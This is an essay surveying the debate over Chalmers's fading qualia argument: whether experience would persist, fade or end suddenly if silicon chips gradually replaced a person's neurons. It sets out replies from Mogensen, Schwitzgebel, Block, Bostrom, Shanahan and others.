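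This reply succeeds if the trapped patient is a functional isomorph of the person they used to be, but it is less clear that Searle was describing such a patient. He says that the chips duplicate "certain input-output functions" of the brain, and he suggests that the parts responsible for consciousness might deteriorate while the chips keep the whole nervous system's outputs normal. The outputs could stay normal even if the remaining neurons were doing something new, such as producing the patient's panic, as long as the chips kept the panic from affecting speech. But then the brain's organization would have changed, so Chalmers's principle would not apply and the case would be compatible with his view. Searle's main purpose was to show that consciousness and behaviour can occur without each other, and he offered the case only as something we cannot rule out in advance.

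A critic could instead deny that Joe has any beliefs about his experience. On this view, silicon can support neither beliefs nor feelings, so as chips replace his neurons, Joe's statements gradually stop expressing anything he thinks. He would then have no false beliefs about his experience. But he would still experience a faint pink, and if Chalmers's reply to Searle is right, he could not think that it was faint. He would be conscious and talk fluently about his experience while having no opinion about it, which still leaves a wide gap between what he experiences and what he thinks.

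### Why matching behaviour would not be enough

Some critics object that the same reasoning would prove too much. Block had imagined a machine that produces normal human behaviour by looking up every response in an enormous stored table, and most people would hesitate to call it conscious. But suppose a series of systems ran from Chalmers to this machine, all behaving exactly alike. It would then seem that experience could neither end suddenly nor fade along the series, so the table would have to be conscious too.

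Chalmers gives two replies. The first is that Joe is a problem because he shares Chalmers's cognitive organization, so he makes the same judgments about his experience and gets them wrong. A system that only behaves like Chalmers need not make those judgments, just as a perfect actor can complain convincingly of a headache without believing that they have one. The systems on the way to the table might be like the actor. The second is that neurons can be replaced with chips one at a time, but there is no obvious way to turn a brain into the table by small steps that all preserve behaviour. If the change needs large steps, it would not be so surprising for experience to end at one of them.

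Chalmers thinks a similar argument could extend beyond exact isomorphs. The principle of organizational invariance is compatible with the view that only his own precise organization gives rise to experience, so he imagines that organization, rather than the material he is made of, changing a little at a time. He thinks his experience would very likely persist as long as he remained rational and his beliefs about it stayed mostly the same. The argument can therefore support the view that people whose brains differ from his in detail are conscious.

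### How much Chalmers claims

Chalmers accepts that Joe is conceivable. Cuda, who had used gradual replacement a decade earlier, disagreed. He argued that if it made sense to describe someone as mistaken in this way about their own experience, it would also make sense to think that we ourselves were, which he thought it clearly does not. Chalmers replies that it does make sense. He rejects the possibility in his own case because he directly experiences bright red, though Joe would say the same and be wrong.

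Since Joe is conceivable, Chalmers can argue only that Joe is unlikely to be possible in our world. In his 2014 paper, he imagines a time when many people have chips in place of part of their brains. If qualia fade, these people have badly degraded experience while insisting that nothing has changed, and Chalmers expects that hardly anyone would believe this of their friends and family. He is probably right, but people would doubt it even if it were true, since the patients would talk and act the same way in either case.

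Chalmers compares the replacement cases to Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary animal that some interpretations of quantum mechanics seem to leave both alive and dead until someone looks. Every interpretation has to account for the cat, and some do so more easily than others, but the cat doesn't settle which one is right. Similarly, he thinks every theory of consciousness has to account for Joe.

Some theorists accept that experience would fade. According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), this follows from the position of Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend integrated information theory. On that theory, a digital simulation of a brain would not be conscious even if it behaved exactly as the brain does. The paper imagines that the patient supports the theory. After the replacement he still insists that he is conscious, but a brain scan then shows him that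 his biological neurons are inactive and that a digital simulation produces everything he says. He could refuse to believe the scan. If he believes it, his theory implies that he is not conscious, though he feels sure that he is.

Chalmers thinks such theorists can avoid contradicting themselves by accepting either that a rational person could be massively mistaken about their own experience or that experience could end suddenly. He considers both much less plausible than the view that qualia survive the replacement, but concedes that accepting one of them is "not obviously wrong."

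## Whether experience could end suddenly or become indeterminate

Chalmers imagines replacing a brain with chips in billions of tiny steps, and philosophers have long distrusted arguments of this form. In the classic example, the sorites paradox, a million grains of sand make a heap. If removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then repeating the step leads to the false conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

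Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites argument. A sorites argument depends on ignoring the vague cases between heaps and non-heaps, whereas he accepts that there might be a continuum between himself and Robot, and objects to what someone in the middle would be like. Mogensen points out that a sorites version would need the premise that if one system in the series is conscious, the system with one more chip is conscious too. Chalmers doesn't need this premise, because he allows for the sake of argument that experience could dim until one last replacement removed a faint remnant.

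Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), who argue in *Position* that only living systems can be conscious, still present the replacement argument as a sorites. In their version, replacing one neuron with a chip makes a negligible difference, so the person's consciousness stays the same. Repeating the step eventually produces an all-silicon brain, which must therefore be conscious too. They cite Chalmers for the argument, but he disowns this version, which is much easier to resist than his own because negligible differences can add up.

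Bekkers and Ciaunica think experience would fade. On their view, a living brain separates an individual from a wider field of consciousness, and each replacement cuts away a little of that individual. They suggest that the patient might find their own thoughts increasingly mechanical or foreign until nothing was left. This blocks the induction. But if the patient notices the change, Chalmers's reply to Searle about the trapped patient applies, and if the patient doesn't notice, they are like Joe.

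They draw a mild analogy to people with artificial limbs, one of whom described "fitting a dead thing to your live body." But an artificial limb does not send the brain the signals that the living limb sent, and its users notice and talk about the difference, whereas the chips in Chalmers's series leave every signal unchanged.

### Mogensen's indeterminacy reply

Mogensen answers the version that Chalmers does defend. He starts from a biological theory on which an experience is a certain kind of activity in neural tissue. On this theory, the same pattern of activity in silicon would not be the experience, just as a clear, drinkable liquid that wasn't H₂O would not be water. He takes the pattern to be brain-wide, partly because of evidence that conscious experience involves what the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls "a coherent brain-scale assembly", in which distant groups of neurons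 process information together. Dehaene sees no reason why a simulation of the right brain architecture could not be conscious.

Chalmers's brain at the game has a pattern of activity, *N*. Replacing his neurons with chips preserves *N*, but as more are replaced it becomes less clear that *N* is still a pattern of *brain* activity, because the word "brain" is vague. An organ with three chips in it is a brain, one made entirely of chips is not (on this theory), and somewhere in between there is no fact of the matter about whether the organ is a brain. If the experience just is *N* occurring in a brain, there is also no fact of the matter about whether someone in that middle range has it.

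Mogensen compares the replacement of Joe's neurons to admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time, while keeping its shape. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes a bronze of Plato or of a slightly less distinct Aristotle. In the same way, Joe never has a pink experience in place of a red one. It becomes indeterminate whether he has the original vivid experience, but it is determinate that he has no other.

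According to supervaluationism, one account of vagueness, a sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. As an invented example, suppose the reasonable cut-offs for "brain" are spread evenly between 40 and 70 percent neural matter.

| Neural matter in the system | Share of cut-offs on which it is a brain | "This system has the vivid experience" |
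|---|---|---|
| 80% | all | true |
| 64% | four-fifths | neither |
| 55% | half | neither |
| 46% | one-fifth | neither |
| 30% | none | false |

If Joe is at 55 percent, "Joe is conscious" is true on half of the cut-offs. Some philosophers treat this share as the sentence's degree of truth, so the sentence becomes slightly less true with each replacement. On Mogensen's account, consciousness fades only in this sense.

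Nor does Joe's experience end at any particular neuron. Thirty percent of the brain's 86 billion neurons is about 26 billion, so the claim that his experience ended at a given one of these is true on only about one cut-off in 26 billion. Supervaluationists do have to accept that "there is some neuron at which it ended" is true, because it is true on every cut-off, but they accept the same odd result about heaps.

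This reply also means that Joe is never both conscious and wrong about his experience. If the cut-off is 55 percent or lower, he has the full experience of the game and describes it correctly. If it is higher, he has no experience, so he is like Robot, whose false reports did not trouble Chalmers much.

Joe still tells everyone that he is definitely conscious, though this is not determinately true. Mogensen replies that Robot makes the same claim, and anyone who thinks Robot is possible has already accepted that. Chalmers's premise about self-knowledge rests on observation, and nobody has observed an uncontroversial case of indeterminate consciousness. The premise therefore gives us no reason to expect Joe to detect his condition.

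The reply is consistent, but it has the odd implication that Joe's headache is never mild and that there is no fact about whether it is throbbing or absent. Someone who knows exactly how much bronze is left in the half-gold statue knows everything worth knowing, and whether to call it "a bronze" is a question about words. In Joe's case, there seems to be a further question of whether his head hurts.

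### Replacing only the visual neurons

Instead of replacing neurons at random, the surgeons could replace only those that carry visual information. If each part of the brain produces its own part of experience, Joe would then hear the crowd and feel his headache but see nothing. He would clearly be conscious, and he would still describe the red and yellow uniforms. Vagueness about what counts as a "brain" would not make it indeterminate whether he is conscious, because his remaining experiences would not be borderline.

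To avoid this, Mogensen relies on an assumption he calls neural holism. On this view, the parts of the pattern produce experiences only by belonging to a whole pattern of brain activity that brings information together across the brain. After the operation on Joe, the pattern still includes visual information, which chips now supply. If the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, Joe has the entire original experience, including the sight of the uniforms. If it doesn't, he has no experience at all. If it is indeterminate whether the pattern counts, every part of his experience is indeterminate too.

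People who go blind from damage to the visual cortex plainly go on hearing and feeling, though holism seems to imply that they would lose those experiences too. Mogensen answers that their remaining neurons take part in a different brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information, whereas Joe's pattern still contains it.

The assumption creates a problem for a biological theorist. If the visual neurons are 20 percent of the brain (again an invented figure), Joe is 80 percent neural. That is above every reasonable cut-off, so he determinately sees the uniforms in full colour, even though every circuit that processes colour is silicon. Many people who doubt that silicon could feel anything would expect him to be blind. On Mogensen's account, silicon can support any one part of a person's experience as long as enough of the rest of the brain is neural.

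He derives neural holism from phenomenal holism, the claim that any part of a person's experience is conscious only because it belongs to their total experience at the time. The derivation also assumes that the total experience is the brain-wide pattern and that its parts are parts of that pattern. Phenomenal holism would explain why the noise of the crowd and the colours of the shirts come together in one experience. It also gets support from global workspace theory, a scientific theory on which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once. Chalmers accepts phenomenal holism with some caveats, so he would have difficulty objecting to this step.

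The main scientific evidence against holism comes from theories like that of the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. If Lamme is right, replacing the visual neurons should remove only Joe's visual experience. But on such a theory people could also have visual experiences that they cannot report, which casts doubt on Chalmers's premise that rational people judge their experience correctly. Mogensen concludes that people who reject holism for this reason should not trust the fading qualia argument either. Block, who accepts a theory much like Lamme's, attacks Chalmers's premise directly.

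However, someone could answer Mogensen by rejecting holism without accepting a local theory. He mentions an argument of this kind by Geoffrey Lee, but thinks his own version of holism is weak enough to escape it. In a 2024 working paper, Mogensen called the need for holism the greatest weakness of his reply.

### Can consciousness have borderline cases?

The reply also requires that consciousness have borderline cases, in which experience is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Schwitzgebel (2023) defends their existence in *Borderline consciousness*, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, Searle, Colin McGinn and Michael Tye, find it impossible to believe in them. One reason is that a faint experience is still an experience. Seeing pale pink is as much a colour experience as seeing scarlet. However faint we make an experience, we never seem to reach something halfway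 between feeling and not feeling.

Michael Antony (2008) and Jonathan Simon (2017) have tried to turn the intuition into an argument. Simon starts from the idea that any borderline case of a word can be described in a way that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. Describing how much hair a man has left, for example, can show why he is borderline bald. But if we can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us and has no experience, no physical description can show that a creature is borderline conscious. Antony likewise argues that consciousness fails some of the conditions for conceiving of a borderline case.

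A biological theorist could reply that people can tell from a chemical description that something is borderline water only if they know that water is H₂O. Likewise, someone might be able to tell from a description of Joe's brain that he is borderline conscious only if they knew which brain activity is identical to experience. Mogensen cites Geoffrey Hall (2023) for the view that arguments like Simon's and Antony's face significant challenges.

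Schwitzgebel argues that borderline experience is hard to imagine because people who try look for what it would be like, and if they find something, they have imagined a determinate experience. Failing to imagine it is therefore no sign that borderline cases are impossible.

Evolution gives us a reason to believe in borderline cases of consciousness. Single-celled organisms evolved into human beings through billions of years of small changes, so if consciousness has a sharp boundary, it seems that some unconscious animal must have had a nearly identical conscious offspring. Mogensen finds this incredible, and thinks people who deny borderline cases are left with the extreme views that everything is conscious or that nothing is. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021) describes a popular twentieth-century view on which experience is just what cognition is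 like "from the inside". On that view, experience comes into being gradually as sensing, acting and learning evolve.

Gradual development does not by itself require borderline cases. A lamp on a dimmer can brighten gradually from nothing, yet at every moment it gives off either some light or none. If the first experience in evolution was extremely faint, a sharp beginning would be much less surprising than the sudden appearance of an experience as rich as watching a basketball game. Faint experience does not help a biological theorist with the case of Joe, because Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person would have very faint experience and describe it as vivid.

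Mogensen also argues that ruling out borderline cases of consciousness from the start comes close to begging the question. What counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so anyone who thinks that consciousness is brain activity already has a reason to think that it can be borderline. The same is true of nearly every mainstream theory of the physical basis of consciousness. Peter Carruthers, who identifies consciousness with a certain way of broadcasting information through the mind, accepts that it may be indeterminate whether a given animal is conscious.

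Mogensen is right that the defender of organizational invariance cannot simply assume that consciousness is sharp, with no borderline cases. The defender could appeal to an independent argument for sharpness, such as Simon's, but if that argument succeeded it would also count against most functionalist theories, since functionalists too must explain what happens when a system's organization changes little by little into one that produces no experience. The bare intuition that consciousness is sharp is little help to Chalmers, because he gives little weight to the equally natural intuition that a crowd could not be conscious.

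### A sharp cut-off that nobody can find

Epistemicists think that vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot discover. On their view, a collection of grains becomes a heap at a precise number. If they are right, replacing some particular neuron turns Joe's brain into something that is not a brain, and his vivid experience ends there. A sudden end would also fit the view that "conscious" is a sharp term.

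Mogensen argues that a sudden end to experience need not be mysterious. He imagines repeatedly writing a sentence saying that someone called Teru has bright yellow socks on, pressing more lightly on the pencil each time. The writing becomes fainter until there is no sentence on the page, but every version that still counts as a sentence describes the socks as bright yellow, not as paler. The vehicle, which is the writing, degrades gradually, while the content stays the same until it disappears.

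He suggests that Joe's experience could degrade in the same way. When people attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly find the blue of the sky, and they rarely or only with difficulty notice features of the experience apart from what it represents. Joe's experience might therefore weaken as a vehicle of representation while still representing bright uniforms and a loud crowd. Joe would have nothing to misreport, and we should not be surprised if he noticed no change.

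The analogy with fading writing makes a sudden loss of content easy to understand, but it may not do the same for a sudden loss of feeling. When the writing becomes too faint to count as a sentence, the only change on the page is slightly less graphite, whereas Joe loses a throbbing headache when his experience ends. A critic will want to know how a small material change could do that, and will not be satisfied to hear that the change falls at the edge of what counts as a brain. Someone who already identifies the headache with brain activity can reply that the material change and the loss of the headache are the same event.

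### Sudden change from a smooth law

Experience might end suddenly during gradual neuron replacement, whether or not "conscious" is a vague word. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) argue in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia* that Chalmers falls into a "gradualist trap" by assuming that an abrupt change at a high level needs an abrupt change at the level below. Many systems spend most of their time close to a stable state, and a minute change in the underlying conditions can destroy that state, which mathematicians call a bifurcation.

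Their example, which Mogensen sets out, uses *H* for the vividness of a person's experience and *L* for a value that corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. The rate at which vividness changes over time is

*dH/dt* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵.

Vividness settles where this rate is zero and small disturbances die away. If we start from a vivid state and lower *L* slowly, we get the following values.

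| *L* | Vividness once it has settled |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| −0.10 | 0.94 |
| −0.20 | 0.85 |
| −0.24 | 0.77 |
| −0.26 | 0 |

When *L* passes −0.25, the vivid stable state disappears and the system can settle only at zero. The value it settles at therefore jumps, even though the equation is continuous.

The settled values in this example skip the intermediate stages that Chalmers would expect even in a very steep change, as with the pencil balanced on its point. But as Mogensen points out, vividness still passes through every value between about 0.7 and zero as it falls. The fall can also be slow. With *L* at −0.26, vividness falls by only about 1 percent per unit of time when it is near 0.71, and we do not know how long a unit is. The bifurcation may therefore shorten the stage in which Joe has dim experience and calls it vivid, but it does not remove that stage.

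One could add that only a stable level of vividness counts as being conscious, so that experience stops as soon as stability is lost. Mogensen objects that any vividness above zero is already some experience, whether or not it is stable. He also finds no positive reason to believe that vividness obeys an equation of this kind. Sudden changes in neural activity might be evidence for one in an ordinary brain, but that activity stays the same throughout the replacement series, so the equation would have to connect vividness directly to what the parts are made of.

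### Less experience without fainter experience

Nick Bostrom proposes that Joe's experience could diminish without changing in quality. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), he argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, and so more experience than one brain alone, although neither experience is more intense. He then argues that the number of experiences need not be a whole number.

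His main example is a computer with unreliable parts. One part should output 1 only if both inputs are 1, but it responds correctly 99 percent of the time, with random errors. A program of a thousand such operations would run perfectly by luck about once in 23,000 attempts. Suppose running the program on a reliable machine produces experience, and consider only the lucky runs. If the parts are almost perfectly reliable, the machine is surely running the program, but if their outputs are pure chance, it isn't, even when the right sequence happens to occur. Similarly, the three people who raised flags by following a script did not detect changes in the light.

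Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience stops at some exact level of unreliability between these extremes. It can't disappear piece by piece either, since every part is equally unreliable. He concludes that the amount of experience varies smoothly, so a machine might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience with the same quality as the full stream. He also mentions the alternative that it is indeterminate whether the machine runs the program, which is close to Mogensen's approach. He suggests that fractional amounts could describe such cases more precisely.

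If Joe's experience diminished in this way, red would never turn pink, and he would have no change in quality to notice. Bostrom claims only that this undercuts one argument for organizational invariance, which might be plausible on other grounds.

Mogensen objects that we need to know what happens at the end of the series. If every reduction in quantity preserves the quality of the experience, Robot is conscious after all. If quality is preserved until the last step and then vanishes, experience ends suddenly, and Bostrom does not dispute Chalmers's case against that. I think this objection is weaker than it looks, because a quantity that shrinks smoothly to zero does not jump, even if there is a last point at which some of it is left. But it is still hard to understand how anyone could have a hundredth of a headache that hurts exactly as much as a whole one.

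More seriously, Bostrom's unreliable parts differ from reliable ones in what they would do, and so in their causal organization, whereas Joe's chips respond to every input just as his neurons did. Bostrom's example gives a reason to think that the quantity of experience depends on how reliably a system carries out its organization, but not on whether the system is made of neurons or silicon.

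## Whether a person whose experience faded would be able to tell

Mogensen and Bostrom try to describe the replacement series so that Joe makes no mistake about his experience. Other critics accept that Joe's red could fade to pink while he went on calling it vivid, and they don't think this should surprise anyone. If they are right, the argument fails at its sixth step, the premise that rational, unimpaired conscious beings do not make such large mistakes about their experience.

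One objection to the premise appeals to ordinary mistakes. Schwitzgebel has long argued that people are poor judges even of their current experience. Some say they constantly feel their feet in their shoes and see fine detail across the whole visual field, while others say they experience only one or two things at a time. He thinks the two groups disagree about facts rather than words, so at least one is badly wrong. One possible source of error is that checking whether you feel your feet may produce the feeling, much as opening a fridge turns on its light.

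These mistakes concern what people experience outside the focus of attention, but Joe is wrong about a red shirt he is staring at. Chalmers limits his premise to judgments that people make without distraction, so these mistakes mostly don't count against it. Schwitzgebel's main objection doesn't rely on ordinary mistakes.

### Whose reports to trust

Schwitzgebel's *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a post on his blog The Splintered Mind, starts with the person Chalmers hopes to persuade. This person suspects that silicon might be the wrong material for experience, so they don't take Robot's word when it says it sees vivid red. Anyone who did would already believe that Robot was conscious and would not need the argument.

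Schwitzgebel describes two forms this distrust could take. Robot might be introspecting, or examining its own mind, and getting the answer wrong. Or introspection might require experience, in which case Robot is not introspecting and only produces the words an introspecting person would.

He calls Chalmers Entity 0 and Robot Entity N, where N is the number of neurons that the surgeons replace. Every entity in the series gives the same report. To accept the argument, the doubter has to disbelieve Entity N while believing the entities before it. But Entity N−1 has only one neuron left, and it would be odd to trust its report and dismiss Robot's.

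Chalmers could answer that any fading would be over long before Entity N−1, so his argument only requires the doubter to trust entities nearer the middle. Schwitzgebel considers two entities a short distance apart, I and J, with J closer to Robot. J is close enough to Robot that if Robot is not conscious, we can assume J isn't either, but I might still have some faded experience. The percentages below are invented.

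| Entity | Share of neurons replaced | What it reports | What the doubter should think of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | vivid red | trustworthy |
| I | 50% | vivid red | unclear |
| J | 55% | vivid red | no more trustworthy than Robot's |
| N | all | vivid red | not to be trusted |

The doubter has the same reason to distrust J as to distrust Robot. Entity I has almost the same makeup as J and exactly the same organization, so it is not obvious why we should trust its report. We could extend our trust in Chalmers down the series or our distrust of Robot up it. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer either direction, or to stop at a particular entity.

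A defender could reply that the premise covers only conscious beings. The doubter distrusts Robot and J because they may have no experience, but Entity I has some in the case at issue. On this reply, trust should depend on whether an entity is conscious, not on how close it is to Robot.

This gives the doubter a principled place to change their attitude, but it doesn't explain why the change would be justified. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that Robot has no experience. On that assumption, the report of vivid red is true at one end of the series and false at the other, although the words and the organization behind them never change. Chalmers's premise requires that the report never become badly false while any experience remains. But a doubter who accepts that this organization can produce a false report in Robot has little reason to think that a remnant of experience would prevent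 one in Entity I.

Showing that introspection is infallible would not help Chalmers either. Someone who accepts its infallibility could still hold that Entity I, like Robot, is not really introspecting when it reports vivid red. Chalmers would then need a reason to think that Entity I is introspecting.

### The introspection module

Schwitzgebel also explains why Joe's mistake would be unsurprising. He imagines that all introspection happens in one small part of the brain, the Introspection Module, which sends queries to other parts and bases its judgments on the signals they return. When someone looks at a ripe tomato, the module queries the occipital lobe, which processes vision, and receives the signal that normally accompanies an experience of red. The person then judges that they are experiencing red.

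Now suppose surgeons replace the occipital lobe with chips that produce no experience of red, and leave the module alone. The chips send every signal the neurons would have sent, so the module receives its usual input and the person still judges that they are experiencing vivid red. This judgment is false, but we should expect it given the surgery.

A car's fuel gauge can be wrong in the same way. A simple gauge measures the height of a float in the tank, so it is reliable as long as the tank holds only petrol. If someone fills the tank with water, the needle points to full even though the gauge is working properly, and years of accurate readings with petrol would give no reason to expect the error.

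Schwitzgebel admits that real introspection is unlikely to be so simple. But because the chips preserve the brain's organization, whatever processes produce a person's reports will receive the same signals whether or not the chips support experience.

A critic could object that experience is not separate from our awareness of it, so introspection is not like reading a gauge. Some philosophers hold that a judgment about one's present experience contains that experience, so a person who thinks "I am experiencing *this*" cannot be wrong about what "this" refers to. If so, Joe's thought refers to his faint pink experience and is true. But Joe also thinks that the experience is vivid and that scarlet and crimson shirts look different to him, and containing the faint pink would not make either of those thoughts true.

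### Whether Joe has a pathology

Chalmers says Joe has "no functional pathology", because Joe's processes work just as well as Chalmers's own. Block rejects this description in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). According to Mogensen, Block argues that on a natural reading Joe does have a pathology, since the processes people use to introspect misfire completely in him. Schwitzgebel agrees and quotes Block's remark that this pathology is "one of the conditions that makes introspection unreliable".

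Block adds that Chalmers begs the question if he defines pathology by fine-grained functional organization. The dispute is about whether two systems with the same organization can differ in their experience. If they can, they might also differ in how well they know their experience, so one could have a pathology that the other lacks.

The disagreement depends on what "unimpaired" means in Chalmers's premise. If it means that a person's parts interact as they do in a healthy human being, then Joe is unimpaired by stipulation. But the healthy people whose introspection we trust all have brains made of neurons, so it is unclear how far our evidence about them extends to Joe. If "unimpaired" means that a person's introspection is correct about their experience, the premise is almost trivially true, but Joe is not unimpaired. Chalmers needs a sense of the word on which the premise is well supported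 and Joe is still unimpaired.

The best candidate is probably rationality in the everyday sense. Chalmers says that Joe makes no unusually poor inferences, has no psychiatric disorder that biases his thinking, and seems thoughtful and reasonable. We can describe Joe this way without assuming that organization determines experience, so Block's charge of circularity does not apply. However, rational people form false beliefs when their evidence is misleading, as when a careful driver who doesn't know there is water in the tank believes the fuel gauge.

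Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to state his assumptions about introspection more clearly and give them a firmer basis. He would not be surprised if someone found a way to do so, since something about Joe is obviously bizarre.

Schwitzgebel also endorses Block's observation that familiar cases "provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Chalmers could agree, since that is part of why he finds Joe implausible. But no familiar case involves a half-silicon brain, so these cases may be weak evidence of how well someone with such a brain would know their own experience.

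### Blindness denial

Anton syndrome is the closest thing to a precedent for losing experience without noticing. People with the syndrome are blind because of brain damage, usually to the visual areas at the back of the brain, but insist that they can see. They may describe a room incorrectly or blame the lighting when they walk into a chair. Mogensen points out that Joe would be in a similar position if surgeons replaced only his visual neurons and he lost only his visual experience. Since we already accept that these patients are blind without noticing, Mogensen thinks Chalmers needs to explain why it is much harder to believe the same of Joe.

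Chalmers attributes this to damage in the patients' ability to form beliefs, and says that in such a condition "anything goes". They might as well believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, in contrast, makes nothing up. If you ask him how many fingers you are holding up, he answers correctly, because the chips process visual information as well as his neurons did, whereas a person with Anton syndrome can only guess.

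This is a real difference, though "anything goes" is probably too strong, since people can have a delusion about one subject and think sensibly about others. The difference matters only if it makes Joe's error less likely. The patients are wrong because of brain damage, whereas Joe would be wrong because an intact process received its usual signals in unusual circumstances. His error therefore has an explanation too, one that involves no poor reasoning.

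Other conditions also separate abilities from awareness. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can often guess correctly what is there. A University of Reading thesis by Fletcher examines conditions in which, as the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz described them, people keep some ability without acknowledging any awareness. Fletcher finds that people with these conditions always lose some function too, including some of their ability to tell stimuli apart.

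This helps the defender, because Joe would be an exception to the pattern. But doctors discover these conditions through what patients say and do. If someone's reports stopped matching their experience while all their abilities stayed intact, they would not complain to a doctor, and no examination would reveal the problem. The medical record would therefore be the same whether or not such people existed.

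### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a "chip test" in which surgeons replace parts of a person's brain with chips, a piece at a time, and the person checks whether any of their experience has gone. If they lose none of it, that is evidence that chips of this kind can support consciousness.

David Billy Udell and Schwitzgebel criticized this test in a 2021 article, and Schwitzgebel's objection to Chalmers draws on it. People who want to run the test are unsure whether the chips support experience, so they should also be unsure whether to believe someone whose brain is full of them. If the chips copy the neurons perfectly, the patient will report that nothing has changed, whatever has happened to their experience. We can predict that report before the surgery, so it gives us no evidence about whether the experience changed.

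Using less exact chips would not solve the problem, because if a patient then reported that their vision had gone, we would not know whether silicon had failed to support visual experience or the chips had sent the wrong signals.

The criticism damages the chip test more than it damages Chalmers's argument. Schneider needs the patient's report to be evidence that experience has survived. Chalmers already knows what Joe will say, and argues that it would be very surprising for a conscious person to say it and be so wrong. But he still assumes that human introspection remains reliable in brains that are partly silicon, and Udell and Schwitzgebel think a doubter has no reason to accept this.

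### A theory that has to accept fading

Integrated information theory is one way to accept fading, because it allows systems that do the same job to differ in consciousness. Its defenders measure consciousness by Φ (phi), the degree to which a system's parts work together as a whole that cannot be reduced to separate pieces, which requires feedback between the parts. In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Murray Shanahan describes two small systems from the theory's literature that do the same job. One contains feedback and has some Φ, while the other passes signals only forward and has none. Tononi and Koch expect an ordinary computer to have very little Φ, because each of its transistors depends on only a few others, whatever program it runs.

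Integrated information theory does, however, allow silicon chips to be a physical basis for consciousness, as Moon and Pae (2018) point out in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*. If each chip in Chalmers's series influenced its neighbours as the old neuron did, the brain might keep its feedback and much of its Φ. Shanahan therefore changes the procedure so that tiny robots in the brain relay each neuron's signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron. Once the computer is simulating two connected neurons, it also simulates the connection between them. The physical feedback gradually disappears, so Φ falls and experience should fade, while the person's behaviour stays the same.

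In Shanahan's story, Tononi learns from a brain scan that he has become a simulation. Shanahan calls this patient "Twin Tononi" and argues that he would give up his theory before his claim to be conscious. Tononi and Koch call their consciousness "the one fact I am absolutely certain of", and whatever makes Tononi say this has a counterpart in his twin. But the twin's change of mind need not persuade Tononi, because the twin would say the same thing whether or not he was conscious. His certainty is therefore no better as evidence than Robot's report.

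Shanahan's harder question for Tononi is how he knows that he himself is conscious. According to Tononi's theory, he is conscious because his brain has high Φ, but people don't find out that they are conscious by measuring Φ. Shanahan describes an imaginary system that could measure its own Φ. If we built it from parts that gave it high Φ, it would calculate that it was conscious, and if we rebuilt it from parts that gave it low Φ, it would calculate that it was not. Human brains do not work this way. Tononi's claim to be conscious and his twin's have matching causes, and the amount of Φ plays no part in either.

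Tononi could reply that the feedback that gives his brain its high Φ helps cause what he says, even though his twin can say it without that feedback. In the same way, petrol lifts the float in a fuel tank, although water can lift it too. This would explain how he can be right about his own experience while his twin is wrong, but it would not let him tell which of the two he was.

Shanahan also imagines that someone tortures Twin Tononi and then switches him back to his original neurons. Tononi would remember agony, although on his own theory he had felt nothing at the time. He could say that the memory was false but unpleasant, so Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memory erased before the switch back. If the theory is right, he would gain the money and feel nothing. Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. But refusing would be sensible even for someone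 90 percent sure of the theory, who would still see a one in ten chance of being tortured. The case shows how confident in the theory a person would have to be to accept, but not that the theory is false.

Michael Cerullo used the fading and dancing qualia arguments in a critique of integrated information theory published the same year. According to Moon and Pae, he does not analyse the cases in detail. He mainly objects that the theory covers only what he calls incognitive consciousness, which amounts to consciousness without a subject. On this view, the theory allows fading because it ignores how people come to know about their experience.

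Moon and Pae pose a dilemma for defenders of integrated information theory about Mary, whose experience of red fades as chips replace her neurons. If defenders say that she would notice, they face Chalmers's reply to Searle that nothing in the brain's processing has changed to support a new belief. If they say that she would not notice, they have to accept that experience can fade unnoticed, which is very hard to believe. Tononi already accepts that a simple light sensor has a tiny amount of consciousness, and he argues that science often overturns common sense. Moon and Pae reply that the theory is too untested to overrule common sense. They add that it also starts from supposedly self-evident claims about experience, so its defenders cannot dismiss other intuitions without explaining why they keep these.

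The complaint about double standards is only partly fair. "I am having an experience" is a much safer starting point than "a person with half a silicon brain would notice if their experience faded", and someone can accept the first while doubting the second. But Moon and Pae also make an argument they call the paradox of certainty. If Mary can be wrong about her experience without being able to tell, we might be like her, so we cannot be certain that we are conscious. The theory begins with that certainty, so if the theory is true, we lose our reason to believe it.

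This does not follow, since Mary's error does not show that people with ordinary brains make it. But someone who accepts fading can no longer base their certainty merely on judging themselves to be conscious, because Mary would make the same judgment.

### What a defender can still say

Moon and Pae conclude that an experience must be accessible, meaning that its subject could become aware of it even if they are not aware of it now. If this were true, Joe's situation would be close to impossible, since he could not notice that his red had turned pink however closely he attended to it. But local theories of visual experience like Lamme's conflict with this condition, so the defender cannot just assume it against Block.

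The defender can also say that the critics have shown only that Joe's error would have an explanation, which does not make it likely. Joe would be wrong about nearly everything he feels, sees and hears, even while paying close attention and reasoning well. Even if people sometimes misjudge their experience, a defender can reasonably find an error this large unlikely.

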